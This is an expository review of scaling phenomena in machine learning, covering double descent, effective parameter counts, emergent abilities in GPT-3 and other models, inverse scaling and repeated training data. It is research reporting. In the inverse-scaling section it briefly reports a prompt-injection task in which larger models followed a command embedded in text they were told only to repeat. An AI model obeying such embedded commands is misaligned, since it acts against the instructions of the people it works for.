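Textbooks drew the U-shaped curve against model complexity, but most double descent curves are plotted against the number of parameters. In *A U-turn on Double Descent*, Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) argue that this substitution created the apparent conflict between the two curves, at least outside neural networks. They reproduced Belkin and colleagues' experiments on trees, boosting and regression, and found that each plot adds parameters in one way and then switches to another.

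The trees are the clearest case. Up to the peak, the original experiment uses a single decision tree and gives it more leaves. A tree cannot usefully have more leaves than there are training examples, so beyond the peak the experiment adds parameters by averaging more full-grown trees. When Curth and colleagues fixed the number of trees and added leaves, the error fell and then levelled off or rose. When they fixed the number of leaves and added trees, the error only fell. By switching earlier from adding leaves to adding trees, they could move the peak or remove it. They found the same result for boosting, which adds small trees one after another to correct the remaining errors. There the original experiment had switched from adding rounds of boosting to averaging several boosted models.

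In regression the switch is harder to see, because the experimenter only adds features. Curth and colleagues proved that beyond p = n, the minimum-norm solution is equivalent to a two-stage procedure that first condenses the p features into n combinations without using the targets, then fits n weights to those combinations by ordinary least squares. The number of fitted weights therefore stops growing at n, and further features only improve the combinations. By varying the number of combinations separately from the number of features, they moved the peak away from p = n, removed it, or produced several peaks. Some peaks appeared in models that never fitted their training data perfectly.

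This is strong evidence that the peak for trees and boosting reflects a choice in the design of the experiment. The evidence is weaker for regression, because anyone who keeps adding features and trains to completion by gradient descent will pass through the switch at p = n without choosing to. Curth and colleagues describe their account as complementary to the theory based on singular values.

Their replacement for the parameter count is based on the weights that all these methods give the training targets. Each method's prediction for a new input is a weighted sum, a₁y₁ + … + aₙyₙ, where the y's are the n training targets and the a's are the weights. The effective number of parameters is n times the sum of the squared a's, averaged over the test inputs. A method that averages the k nearest training examples gives each a weight of 1/k, so its effective number is n/k. This equals n if the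 method copies the single nearest example, and 1 if it always predicts the average of all the training targets.

Plotted against the effective number of parameters, the three double-descent curves became U-shaped. Beyond the threshold, extra features or trees spread each prediction over more training examples, which lowers the effective number of parameters and so moves the model to the left on the horizontal axis.

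*Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well* (2024), a follow-up, gives another reason why statisticians had not seen a second descent. They often measured error at the training inputs, with fresh noise in the targets. A model beyond the threshold reproduces the training target at each of those inputs, so adding parameters doesn't change its error there.

Allerbo and Schön (2026), in *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity*, object that the effective number rules out double descent by construction. The simple regression above illustrates this. If the noise in each target has variance s², the noise in a prediction has variance s² times the sum of the squared a's, so the effective number is proportional to the variance part of the test error. At g = 0.5, 0.9, 1.1, 2 and 10, it is 1, 9, 10, 1 and 0.11 times n, matching the variance column of the table. A plot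 of test error against the effective number therefore always puts the models with the most variance at the right-hand edge, and a peak caused by variance cannot appear in the middle. Bias could still change the curve's shape, so the U is not quite guaranteed, but it is much weaker evidence than it looks.

Allerbo and Schön propose a measure of model complexity that does not depend on the error. It equals 1 minus the average squared cosine of the angle between the feature vectors that a model assigns to two random inputs. If every input has the same features, the model can only output a constant, and the complexity is 0. If the feature vectors are all perpendicular, the model can treat each input separately, and the complexity is 1. For models whose features change during training, they use the gradient of the output with respect to the parameters as the feature vector, and average over training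 with more weight on the steps that reduced the loss most.

They then reran the experiments, and their measure divides the models into two groups.

| Model | Curth and colleagues' effective number | Allerbo and Schön's measure |
|---|---|---|
| Random Fourier features | U-shaped curve | second descent remains |
| Random forests | U-shaped curve | second descent remains |
| Gradient boosting | U-shaped curve | second descent disappears |
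| Neural networks | not tested | second descent disappears |

The second descent remains when the features stay fixed during training. When the features change, the largest models are less complex by this measure than medium-sized ones. Allerbo and Schön also suspect that the second descent on the MNIST digits is an artefact, because it began exactly where Belkin and colleagues switched from reusing trained weights to starting from random ones. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Belkin and colleagues also saw a peak when they used random weights throughout. Allerbo and Schön saw such a peak on CIFAR-10 too, but only when they plotted test error against the number of hidden units.

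The two measures of complexity move in opposite directions as a forest gains trees, and neither is the one correct definition. Averaging more trees makes each prediction less sensitive to noise in any one training target, which lowers the effective number of parameters. It also lets the forest represent a wider range of functions, which raises Allerbo and Schön's measure.

Another candidate measure for neural networks is effective dimensionality, roughly the number of directions in parameter space that the data determine. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) reports that it rises up to the threshold and then falls, in both a ResNet18 and a linear model. Curth and colleagues had rejected a closely related measure, arguing that in linear regression it does not fall once p exceeds n, so even the linear case is disputed.

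Changing the axis is of limited use for forecasting. A developer chooses the number of parameters before training, and test error does peak when plotted against that number. The effective number depends on the fitted model, and Allerbo and Schön's measure for neural networks depends on the whole course of training. To forecast with either, the developer would first have to predict its value for the larger model.

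### Double descent and universal compression

Cheng and Spiegel analyze the peak using data compression. A model that assigns probability q to an outcome can encode that outcome in −log q units, so the model's test loss is also its average code length on new data. Universal compression is the theory of how short such codes can be when the coder knows only the family that the data's source belongs to.

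They compare the trained network with a Bayes predictor. Training keeps one setting of the parameters. A Bayes predictor averages the predictions of all settings, weighted by how well each fits the data and by how plausible it was beforehand. They proved that the excess test loss of the trained network is at most the sum of four terms:

- a term for the mismatch between the true source and the closest member of the model family
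- the unavoidable cost of not knowing which member of the family produced the data
- the extra cost of the particular prior plausibilities that the Bayes predictor uses
- the largest gap, over the whole family, between the trained network and the Bayes predictor

The unavoidable part of the error can only grow as the model family gets larger, so it cannot explain the second descent. Cheng and Spiegel suspect that the gap between the trained network and the Bayes predictor explains it. At the threshold, training has to produce an extreme parameter setting that fits the noise, while the Bayes predictor averages over many settings and so does not depend on an extreme one.

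To test this, they trained convolutional networks of many widths on CIFAR-10. To approximate the Bayes predictor, they added random noise to the training steps so that the parameters moved among plausible settings, then averaged the predictions from eight such runs. With 20% label noise, test loss peaked sharply for the ordinary networks but had no pronounced peak for the averaged predictions.

They then made every label random, which reduces the mismatch term to zero because a network can give all ten classes exactly equal probability. The best possible loss is then the natural logarithm of 10, or 2.303. At width 14, near the threshold, the average had a loss of 2.303 and the ordinary networks 8.659. A loss of 8.659 corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 5,800 for the correct label, so the networks were confidently wrong about unpredictable labels. The peak persisted without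 any mismatch, so mismatch cannot be its only cause.

For now, the experiments support the explanation more than the theorem does. Cheng and Spiegel point out that the theorem gives only an upper limit on the loss, and they have not established how close that limit is for deep networks. The limit can peak without the loss peaking. Cheng and Spiegel also did not estimate the unavoidable cost, the cost of the prior or the largest gap. The gap they measured is guaranteed to be a lower limit on the theoretical one only if the sampling of parameter settings is perfect, which they could not show. The random-label experiment does not establish that the gap dominates in other settings. The experiments also fit the older account, in which the peak is variance and averaging removes it.

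Averaging over parameter settings is not certain to remove the peak either. *Bayesian Double Descent* (2025) argues that Bayesian estimators can also have a double-descent curve. The results are compatible because a Bayes predictor's performance depends on its prior. Nakkiran and colleagues note that the Bayes-optimal estimator's average error over problems drawn from its prior never increases with more data or a larger model, but this is not guaranteed for a single fixed problem.

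## Sudden gains in arithmetic and other tasks, 2020 to 2022

Double descent is a pattern in test error, but in large language models, test loss has mostly fallen smoothly with scale. The surprises have come from downstream tasks, and the best-known case is addition. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, along with seven smaller versions. All eight were trained on 300 billion tokens, so the larger versions used more compute but no more text.

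### Few-shot prompting

Researchers had usually adapted a pretrained model to a new task by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on thousands of examples of that task. Brown and colleagues kept the parameters fixed and put the task in the prompt, the text that the model continues. In few-shot prompting, the prompt contains some solved examples followed by an unsolved one, and the model's continuation counts as its answer. For two-digit addition, the prompt contained 50 solved questions, such as "What is 48 plus 76?", followed by a new one. One-shot prompting gives a single solved example, and zero-shot prompting gives none.

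This made it easy to test one model on dozens of tasks it had not been trained to do. It also meant that the developers had not aimed for any particular score. They had trained the model only to reduce its pretraining loss, and its skill at addition was a by-product.

### GPT-3's arithmetic scores

Brown and colleagues wrote 2,000 random problems for each of ten kinds of arithmetic and counted an answer only if it was exactly right. Their few-shot scores for addition, in per cent, were:

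| Parameters | Two-digit | Three-digit | Four-digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.0 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| 350 million | 4.1 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 760 million | 3.5 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| 1.3 billion | 4.5 | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| 2.7 billion | 8.9 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 6.7 billion | 11.9 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| 13 billion | 55.5 | 8.40 | 0.40 |
| 175 billion | 100.0 | 80.4 | 25.5 |

On three-digit sums, the smallest model got 3 of the 2,000 problems right, and the 6.7-billion-parameter model, which was 54 times larger, got only 18. The next model, with 13 billion parameters, got 168, and the largest got about 1,600. Longer sums needed larger models. The 13-billion-parameter model got more than half of the two-digit sums right but had barely started to improve on four-digit sums.

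A forecaster who had only the first six scores on three-digit arithmetic would have missed the rise. A straight line on logarithmic axes through the first and sixth scores gives 1.2% at 13 billion parameters and 3.9% at 175 billion. A line through the sixth and seventh scores is too high instead, passing 100% at about 27 billion parameters.

The largest model had probably not memorised the answers. Brown and colleagues searched the training data for their three-digit addition problems and found only 17 of the 2,000. Many of the wrong answers also looked like failed calculations, such as sums in which the model had not carried a 1.

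Two features of the experiment make the jump harder to interpret. First, it included no model between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, a nearly 14-fold difference in compute, so it is unknown how steeply accuracy rose between those sizes. Second, the scores depended on the prompt. With one solved example, the 13-billion-parameter model got 73.0% on two-digit addition and 15.4% on three-digit addition, both better than with 50 examples. With no examples, it got 15.4% and 1.4%.

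Performance on most of the tasks in the study improved fairly smoothly as the models got larger. When the models had to restore words whose letters had been rotated, such as "lyinevitab" for "inevitably", few-shot accuracy rose from 4.6% to 37.9% without a plateau. On words spelled backwards, even the largest model's accuracy was only 0.44%.

Current models add such numbers easily, and with fewer than 175 billion parameters. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) tested Llama 3 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters and no special training in arithmetic, on a set of simple additions, and it got every one right. The GPT-3 scores still show what evidence a forecaster would have had. Six successive models gave almost no hint of what the eighth could do, and the size at which the ability appeared later turned out not to be fixed.

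### Predictable loss and unpredictable abilities

In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic compared results like these with the smooth scaling laws for loss. They argued that the two are compatible because any one task is a tiny part of everything a model can write. The score on one task can change quickly while the average over all text changes slowly, just as daily weather varies more than seasonal averages.

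Besides GPT-3's performance on addition, they gave two examples of abrupt change. On MMLU, a set of exam questions where guessing yields 25%, versions of DeepMind's Gopher with under 6 billion parameters scored below 30%, while the full 280-billion-parameter model scored 60%. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, which introduced the test, had reported that GPT-3 also beat chance only at its largest size. The other example was a family of Google models that write computer programs. The share of generated programs that solved a given problem rose from 6% to 13% when model size doubled from 68 to 138 billion parameters. The previous hundredfold increase in size had produced only very small gains.

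These examples are weaker evidence of a sharp rise than the addition results are. The next-largest Gopher model after the one with 280 billion parameters had only 7.1 billion, so a gradual climb between them could have produced the same two scores. The programming score doubled, but from a low starting point.

Ganguli and colleagues also tested an ability that nobody had planned. They gave language models short descriptions of people arrested in Florida and asked whether each person would reoffend. Accuracy rose with model size and reached 63% at 52 billion parameters, close to the 66% of COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring program. The largest model also reproduced COMPAS's racial bias. When the description included race, the model wrongly predicted reoffending 2.21 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS. Ganguli and colleagues do not think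 anyone should use language models for this purpose. They chose the task to show that a model can acquire a questionable ability without its developers noticing, because they never thought to test for it.

### Measuring how sudden a rise is

In 2022, Srivastava and colleagues presented BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks contributed by many researchers, which allowed a more systematic comparison. They proposed two measures, linearity and breakthroughness, of how a score changes as models get larger. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) gives the formulas.

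Linearity and breakthroughness both start from the difference between the highest and lowest scores, with a minus sign if the highest score came from a smaller model than the lowest. Both divide this by a typical step, meaning the change in score from one model to the next. Linearity uses the square root of the mean squared step, while breakthroughness uses the median instead of the mean. One very large step raises the mean a lot but barely affects the median, so a curve that is flat and then jumps has low linearity and very high breakthroughness. With eight models and seven equal upward steps, both measures equal 7.

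Applied to GPT-3's few-shot scores, the formulas give:

| Task | Lowest and highest score (%) | Linearity | Breakthroughness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restoring rotated words | 4.6 and 37.9 | 6.1 | 7.2 |
| Three-digit addition | 0.15 and 80.4 | 2.9 | 321 |
| Restoring reversed words | 0.00 and 0.44 | 4.9 | 7.3 |

Both measures give similar results for reversed words and rotated words, although no model could reverse words, because neither measure depends on how high the scores are. The formulas also ignore the distance between model sizes, so a wide gap between sizes can look like a breakthrough. But this explains little of the result for addition. At GPT-3's eight sizes, a score that rose by the same amount with every doubling of parameters would have a linearity of 5.9 and a breakthroughness of 9.3.

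*Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) compared 12 linear BIG-bench tasks with 6 breakthrough tasks, plotting accuracy against perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss. Accuracy rose gradually on the linear tasks. On the breakthrough tasks, it rose steeply once perplexity on ordinary text fell below 8, a loss of about 2.08. In the models with 30 and 175 billion parameters, the gap between the perplexities of the right and wrong answers began to widen at the same point. The pretraining loss therefore marked where the rise on the breakthrough tasks began, but the researchers identified that point only after seeing the rise.

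### The definition of an emergent ability

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected cases from across the field and called them emergent abilities, defined as abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack. On a graph, the score stays close to random guessing up to some threshold of scale and then rises well above chance. They took the idea from *More Is Different*, a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson, and used the term "phase transition" loosely for the change, without deriving it from any theory of how networks learn.

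"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" (2022) lists the smallest model that showed each ability and the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. The models include LaMDA and PaLM, both from Google. Some of the abilities come from techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting, in which the prompt leads the model to write out intermediate steps.

| Ability | Model family | Compute | Parameters |
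|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-digit addition with written working, after fine-tuning | LaMDA | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ | 40 million |
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 2.3 × 10²² | 13 billion |
| Better results on maths word problems from chain-of-thought prompting | LaMDA | 1.3 × 10²³ | 68 billion |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 175 billion |
| Truthful answers on the TruthfulQA test | Gopher | 5.0 × 10²³ | 280 billion |
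| Judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 540 billion |

Each figure is an upper limit on that family's threshold, which lies somewhere between the listed model and the next smaller one. Wei and colleagues also stress that thresholds differ between families. LaMDA needed about five times as much compute as GPT-3 before it could do three-digit arithmetic. A PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 BIG-bench tasks where the largest LaMDA and GPT-3 models did not, though both were more than twice its size. Better training data may be the reason, but nobody had tested the differences between the models one by one.

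For an appendix to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, two members of the team sorted all 210 BIG-bench tasks by hand to find out which abilities tend to emerge. They labelled tasks as smoothly improving, emergent or flat, and left out 40 that fitted none of these labels, for instance because the scores were too noisy. The topics with the highest share of emergent tasks were analogical reasoning, word sense disambiguation, truthfulness, social reasoning and emotional understanding. Arithmetic and mathematics had a relatively low share, which surprised the team because some of the first examples of emergence came from arithmetic. Visual reasoning had the most flat tasks, 8 out of 13. In MMLU, the largest jumps were in the humanities and social sciences, and the smallest were in science and mathematics. The team saw no clear pattern for predicting which tasks would jump next.

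The sorting also depended on the two researchers' judgement of what counted as near-random, and a task could change category when someone tested a larger model, as in the last row of the table. GPT-3 had failed at comparing word meanings, and Brown and colleagues suggested that this might be because it processes text in only one direction. PaLM processed text the same way but succeeded at a larger size, so a flat curve did not prove that a model of that kind would never learn the task.

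### Two claims in one word

Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could predict emergent abilities "by simply extrapolating the performance improvements on smaller-scale models". CSET points out that their one-sentence definition of emergence includes neither suddenness nor unpredictability, although the rest of the argument relies on both. An ability that grew steadily from nothing would also meet the definition, because it would be absent in small models and present in large ones.

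A sharp rise can still be predictable. The double-descent peak in linear regression, for example, is sharp, but forecasters know before training where it will occur. When a task score is flat across small models, forecasters can't predict a later rise by extending that score, but another measurement on the same models might still reveal progress. Wei and colleagues measured the loss on the correct answers for six emergent tasks and found that it was already improving in models whose scores were no better than chance. This finding later led critics to argue that the scoring itself creates the jumps. Wei and colleagues had already noted that they could not tell from the loss at what scale the scores would rise.

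An ability can also surprise developers even when it grows gradually. The reoffending predictions improved with model size without a sudden jump, but no developer had foreseen them because none had measured them.

Evidence that an ability appears suddenly is therefore not evidence that it is hard to predict from smaller models, or vice versa. GPT-3's addition scores support both claims, but only for a forecaster who had no other information. The term "emergent abilities" is nonetheless still used to mean both. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes the improvements as abrupt and hard to foresee from smaller models. *Agentic Large Language Models* repeated the definition in October 2026, while noting that the suddenness is disputed.

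### Why the jumps worried safety researchers

Developers often test their existing models for dangerous abilities. Ganguli and colleagues warned that a harmful ability might be missing from all the smaller models and appear in a larger one. CSET gives the example of a model that suddenly becomes able to find and exploit critical software flaws. If that ability followed the curve for three-digit addition, six models in a row would fail more than 99% of the tests, and the eighth would pass 80% of them. A developer who took the early failures as evidence of safety would be unprepared for the eighth model.

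Developers have the least time to respond when a model's ability rises both sharply and unexpectedly. If they can foresee a sharp rise, they can put safeguards in place before training the model. If the rise is gradual, regular tests can catch it early, provided that someone has thought to test for that ability.

Testing the new model before release only partly solves the problem. As CSET notes, tests can generally show that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one, and people may later find better ways to draw out abilities that the tests missed. Chain-of-thought prompting, for example, made models much better at mathematics without further training.

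Some risks grow gradually. In Ganguli and colleagues' experiments, larger models wrote more toxic text, and the increase with size was smooth. Their broader concern was that, because loss falls predictably, a company can justify spending millions of dollars on a larger model before it knows what that model will be able to do.

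## Where larger models still do worse before they do better

Scaling studies of language models and image-recognition Transformers generally show no double-descent peak, and *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* concludes that double descent has little practical relevance. Exceptions have appeared in language models trained many times on the same text and in models that generate images. Larger language models have also done worse than smaller ones on some tasks, usually for reasons other than double descent.

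### Why pretraining loss usually has no peak

Developers commonly use early stopping and weight decay, which both flatten the peak. A peak also requires a model that can only just fit its training data, and language models have far more data to fit than most of the image networks that showed double descent. Chinchilla, for example, had 20 next-token predictions to fit for every parameter.

Such a model also sees most passages only once, so it has little chance to memorise them. In Nakkiran and colleagues' terms, its effective model complexity stays well below the number of training samples, so a larger model should do better.

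This argument weakens when developers reuse text, as they increasingly do. Compute is growing faster than the supply of high-quality text, according to *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026). The shortage is worse in mathematics, computer code and languages with little written material.

### Repeated text

In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022), Hernandez, Brown and colleagues trained language models on 100 billion tokens each. In the main experiment, 90% of the tokens were new and 10% came from a small subset that the model saw repeatedly. They kept the 10% share fixed and varied the size of the subset, for example from 1% of the total repeated 10 times to 0.01% repeated 1,000 times.

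The loss was highest at intermediate numbers of repeats. When 0.1% of the data appeared 100 times, a model with 800 million parameters did almost as badly as one with 340 million. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that in this range the model can memorise the subset, but only by using much of its capacity. The damage peaked where the training loss on the repeated text approached zero, as in double descent.

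When 90% of the training text was repeated, the test loss of some 800-million-parameter models fell, rose and fell again during training. At 50%, the loss reached a long plateau instead of rising.

Extrapolating from small models would have missed some of the damage caused by repeated training text. When 10% of the training data was text repeated 122 times, performance stayed close to a power law up to about 100 million parameters, but larger models did worse than that trend. With 1,220 repeats, the damage appeared at smaller sizes, and models with 10 to 100 million parameters did only as well as models 0.55 times their size trained without the repeated text. At a billion parameters, this figure had recovered to 0.8, so a forecast based on the smaller models would have been too pessimistic.

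Hernandez and colleagues gave every model the same number of tokens, which left the larger ones undertrained. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) instead scaled the number of tokens with model size, for models of 34 to 344 million parameters. They also used 10% repeated text and found that loss peaked at intermediate numbers of repeats, where it was 1.0 to 4.2% higher than without repetition.

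That small increase in loss corresponds to a large waste of compute. At 20 tokens per parameter and the worst number of repeats, the largest model only matched a run without repetition that used 67% of the compute, so it wasted 33%. The smallest model wasted 19%. These percentages depend on a three-constant scaling law fitted to six runs, and Chudnovsky and colleagues consider the existence of the peak a more robust finding.

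The most damaging number of repeats fell from about 1,400 in the smallest model to 155 in the largest. Chudnovsky and colleagues fitted this trend with the formula 2.31 × 10¹⁰ · N^(−0.96), where N is the number of parameters. At about 62 billion parameters the formula gives 1, which means no repetition, so it cannot hold at that size.

Repeating the whole training set a few times does much less harm. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) reports that a second pass over one, two or four billion tokens improved models 95 to 100% as much as the same amount of new text would have. With one billion tokens, only the 1- and 2-billion-parameter models ended up worse than after a single pass, and only after 16 or more passes.

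Lovelace and colleagues trained hundreds of models with up to a billion parameters for as many as 16 passes, and added a penalty for repetition to the Chinchilla formula. The simplest version is

L = E + A/N^α + B/(U·(1 + R))^β + P·R·N/U

where U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of extra passes and P is a fitted constant. The first three terms treat repeated tokens as if they were new. The last one adds a cost that increases with the number of passes and the size of the model. Earlier formulas allowed repeated text to lose its value but not to raise the loss.

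Lovelace and colleagues tested a version whose penalty has four fitted constants, using a budget of 500 million distinct tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ operations. The Chinchilla formula predicted that 700 million parameters and ten passes would be best, which gave a perplexity of 20.44. The new formula predicted that 2.2 billion parameters and three passes would be best, which gave a better perplexity of 17.73. The new formula was therefore useful for a model about twice the size of the largest one used to fit it.

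The penalty grows without limit as the model gets larger, so under the formula the loss can start to rise but can't fall again. Hernandez and colleagues did see a recovery at larger sizes, though they repeated only a subset of the data, and repeated it many more times. Anyone who extends the formula to much larger models assumes that no such recovery occurs.

Very strong weight decay reduced P by about 70%. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) also found that weight decay helps and that larger models need more of it.

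A model's test loss can start to rise before its task performance declines. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) repeated small datasets up to 1,000 times during training. Test loss eventually rose, and did so sooner in larger models, but task performance usually declined much later.

### Image generators

Diffusion models generate images by removing noise step by step. In training, the developer adds random noise to a picture, and the network learns to predict that noise. Very large networks that fit their training data perfectly tend to reproduce their training images, even though one might expect them to do well because predicting noise is a form of regression.

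In *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models*, Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026) studied this by training networks of 29,000 to 240 million parameters on 512 to 8,192 small greyscale photographs from CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. They gave each photograph a fixed set of noise patterns and trained for two million steps without regularisation.

As the networks grew, test loss fell, rose to a peak and fell again. The peak was at roughly n × m × d parameters, where n is the number of photographs, m is the number of noise patterns per photograph and d is the number of pixels per photograph. For 2,048 photographs with 8 noise patterns and 1,024 pixels each, that is about 17 million parameters.

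The second descent levelled off above the first minimum, unlike in the usual double-descent curve. With many noise patterns per photograph, the function that best fits the training data moves every noisy picture back towards the training photographs. A larger network comes closer to this function, and so moves further from one that would generate new faces. Beyond the peak, variance falls as in ordinary regression, but bias grows and stays high.

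Developers normally draw fresh noise on every pass through the training data, so m is roughly the number of passes, which is about 2,000 for one standard model trained on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures of 3,072 numbers each, so the rule would put the peak at about 300 billion parameters. Urfin and colleagues do not expect the rule to hold in general, but they argue that the peak usually lies at very large sizes and that the overfitting seen in practice is the rise leading up to it.

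With early stopping, the peak in test loss disappeared and the largest networks did best. A peak remained in the Fréchet Inception Distance, a measure of how closely generated images resemble real ones. Urfin and colleagues suspect that choosing the stopping point by this measure would remove that peak too. They used only one set of photographs, and their networks were much smaller than the leading image generators.

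### The Inverse Scaling Prize

A language model's score on a task can get worse with scale while its pretraining loss improves, which researchers call inverse scaling. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, ran a public contest to find examples. They received 99 submissions and awarded 11 prizes, all of the lowest rank because no task met the criteria for a higher one. The winning tasks included:

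- **NeQA:** The model completes sentences such as "A beagle is not a type of", choosing between "dog" and "pigeon". Small models guessed, while many larger ones ignored the "not" and scored below chance.
- **Memo Trap:** The model has to end a well-known phrase with a different word, such as "Absence makes the heart grow heavy". Larger models were more likely to choose the familiar ending.
- **Modus Tollens:** The model judges whether "John doesn't have a pet" follows from "If John has a pet, then John has a dog" and "John doesn't have a dog". Accuracy fell from nearly 100% in small models to nearly 0% in large ones. The right answer was "Yes" every time, so the small models may simply have favoured that word.

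In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) then tested Google's PaLM models on all 11 tasks. The largest, with 540 billion parameters, used about five times the training compute of any model in the original contest. As the models got larger, scores fell and then rose on six tasks, kept falling on four, and rose throughout on one.

Wei and colleagues suggest that these tasks contain an easier "distractor task". In the beagle question, the distractor is to name what a beagle is. A small model can do neither task and guesses. A medium-sized model can do the distractor task and confidently gives the wrong answer, while a large enough model accounts for the "not". Wei and colleagues call this explanation speculative and did not test it directly, but it fits their finding that the four worsening curves became U-shaped or flat when they added one solved example to the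 prompt, which makes the real task clearer.

On several tasks where PaLM's scores fell and then rose with model size, the largest model still did no better than the smallest. McKenzie and colleagues later tested GPT-4, which was nearly perfect on Modus Tollens but scored below chance, and below every GPT-3 model, on Memo Trap.

Performance can also improve with scale and then get worse. In another winning task, Prompt Injection, the model has to repeat or capitalise a sentence that contains a command, without obeying the command. The loss fell up to about 10²¹ operations of training compute, as models learned to copy the sentence, then rose as larger models began to follow the command. A forecaster who had seen only the smaller models would have expected the loss to keep falling.

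### Inverse scaling in newer models

Inverse scaling also occurs on standard tests, though on a minority of questions. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) compared larger and smaller models from four families that process both images and text. The larger model did worse by the study's criteria in 375 of 10,434 comparisons, or 3.6%. The share was 14% on BLINK, a test of visual perception.

Whether models appear to improve or worsen with scale can depend on the scoring rule. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) found that more capable language models scored better than less capable ones under one rule and worse under another, even though both rules were applied to the same forecasts. The study attributes the worse scores to overcommitment, not to a distractor task, and the problem persisted in the most advanced models tested.

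In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) tested 31 models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters on 1,485 problems from five standard benchmarks. On 115 of the problems (7.7%), models with up to 10 billion parameters beat those with more than 70 billion by an average of 28.4 percentage points. The larger models wrote longer answers to these problems, and Hakim suspected that the elaboration introduced errors.

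To test this, Hakim gave the 115 problems to three small and four large models, with and without an instruction to be brief. The limit was 50 words for mathematics and 10 for reading comprehension. Brevity raised the large models' accuracy from 40.2% to 66.5% and lowered the small models' from 84.4% to 81.3%. The large models overtook the small ones on the problems from two benchmarks, in mathematics and science. On BoolQ, a reading test, the gap did not shrink.

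Luck probably explains part of the original gap, because Hakim selected the problems on which small models had done better. Any change of prompt might have narrowed it. But luck would also have inflated the small models' scores, which fell by only about three points. The instruction therefore probably helped the large models.

### Opposite trends inside a flat average

Wu and Lo (2024) propose in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that non-monotonic curves can explain some sudden jumps in task scores. In their account, performance on easy questions rises, falls and rises again as compute grows, while performance on hard questions falls and then rises. The two trends cancel out at first, so the average stays flat until both groups improve together, and then it jumps.

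Wu and Lo tested 56 models on six multiple-choice tasks, including MMLU, arithmetic and a set of questions in Persian. They scored each question as −(1 − p)², where p is the probability the model assigns to the right answer, rescaled so that the probabilities of the available choices add up to 1. Scores range from −1 (worst) to 0 (perfect). Wu and Lo estimated by eye the amount of compute at which accuracy began to rise sharply. They then ranked the questions by their average score among models below that point and divided them into groups of equal size.

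The invented numbers below show how the cancelling works, with equal numbers of easy and hard questions.

| Model, by increasing compute | p, easy | p, hard | Score, easy | Score, hard | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.25 | −0.42 | −0.56 | −0.49 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.17 | −0.30 | −0.69 | −0.50 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.25 | −0.42 | −0.56 | −0.49 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.40 | −0.16 | −0.36 | −0.26 |
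| 5 | 0.85 | 0.65 | −0.02 | −0.12 | −0.07 |

The average barely changes over the first three models and then climbs steeply. A forecaster who saw only those three averages would have no reason to expect a rise. One who saw the separate scores would have some warning, because scores on the hard questions have already begun to improve by model 3.

Wu and Lo's forecasting method, Slice-and-Sandwich, uses only models below the take-off point. It divides the questions into three groups by difficulty and fits one polynomial to the easy group and another to the hard one. It then extends both curves to higher compute, averages them, and converts the average into accuracy with a straight line fitted to the same small models.

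Slice-and-Sandwich predicted the rise in performance on MMLU, while the standard alternative, an S-shaped curve fitted to accuracy, did not. On arithmetic, the S-shaped curve gave a reasonable forecast but missed the acceleration, which Slice-and-Sandwich predicted.

These successes relied on hindsight. Wu and Lo needed the larger models' results to locate the take-off point. They also chose polynomials that could end in a rise because they had seen both groups improve beyond that point. Their main forecasts used polynomials of degree 5 for easy questions and degree 2 for hard ones. Degree 7 for the easy group, and degrees 4 and 6 for the hard group, gave poor forecasts. On MMLU, lowering the compute limit for the small models from about 3.2 × 10²² to 2.0 × 10²² operations spoiled the degree-5 forecast. A developer forecasting in advance would not know how close the take-off point was.

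The pattern also depends on the measurement. When Wu and Lo used plain accuracy, scores on the hard questions no longer formed a clear U, because they fell and then stayed near zero. When they used the probability of the right answer without rescaling, performance in arithmetic and Persian no longer worsened at any level of compute.

Sorting the questions into easy and hard groups may have created part of the pattern. Suppose the small models are all guessing, but many of them share biases, such as a preference for a certain kind of answer. The hard group will then contain questions where these biases lead to wrong answers, and the easy group will contain questions where they happen to lead to right ones. Models with other biases, whether smaller or larger, will score closer to chance on both groups, which produces a U on the hard questions and an inverted U on the easy ones without any change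 in ability. One of Wu and Lo's easy questions asks what people make from cacao seeds. Three models from the same family, with 70 million, 160 million and 1 billion parameters, gave "chocolate" probabilities of 0.37, 0.71 and 0.32, which looks more like chance than like knowledge gained and lost. Sorting the questions with one set of models and scoring them with another would help show how much of the pattern comes from the sorting.

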